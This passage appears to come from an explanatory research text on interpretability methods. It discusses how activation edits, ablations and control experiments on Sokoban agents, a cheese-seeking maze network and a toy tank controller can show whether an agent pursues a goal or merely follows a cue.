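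Adding random vectors of the same size shows how much any change of that size would affect the agent's behavior. It also helps to require that the agent still complete the task. An agent that was merely disrupted would seldom solve a Sokoban level by the longer route, so disruption is unlikely to explain the high success rates that Bush and colleagues report.

#### Mechanisms that compensate for one another

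Ablation can fail to change behaviour because another part of the network takes over. For example, the tank controller that can also read the pump's power normally uses its flow reading, but it would still keep the core at 60 if an investigator removed that reading. In the navigation study by Arghal and colleagues, replacing the activity at one layer at a time never changed the agent's move. This does not prove that the activity was irrelevant, because other layers may have carried the same information.

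Researchers can address this by editing all the suspected mechanisms together and comparing the result with a change to the world itself. In the maze network, editing eleven channels worked better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. Part of the gap may also exist because the edits were crude, so patching in the entire activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere would give a useful upper limit on what editing can achieve.

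Sometimes the compensation is evidence of a goal. When the 2024 Sokoban study stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually made a better one and followed it. The imposed plan was a disturbance, and the agent corrected for it. This also shows a limit of the Sokoban experiments, because their successful edits changed the agent's routes and next moves but not where it was trying to put the boxes. To redirect the goal, an investigator could edit the channels that the 2025 study found to mark target squares, so that they mark an empty square. The investigator could then see whether the agent delivers boxes to that square and returns to the task after someone moves a box out of the way.

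#### A cue instead of the target

An agent that changes course after an edit may be following a cue that usually accompanies the target, as controller A does. The same may be true of the maze network. The cheese was always visible, so the eleven channels might track a patch of colour rather than cheese. Putting an object of the same colour in the maze, and cheese of a different colour, would show which one the channels track.

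If the agent cannot sense the target, the control experiment is to repeat the edit when the agent gets its information about the target from a different source. For the controller with the flow meter and the pump reading, adding 5 to the meter reading raises the core to 65 while the meter works, but has no effect once the meter has failed and the controller has switched to the pump reading. Adding 5 to the controller's estimate of the core temperature lowers the core to 55 in both cases, and the controller then keeps it there when the room cools or the stream speeds up.
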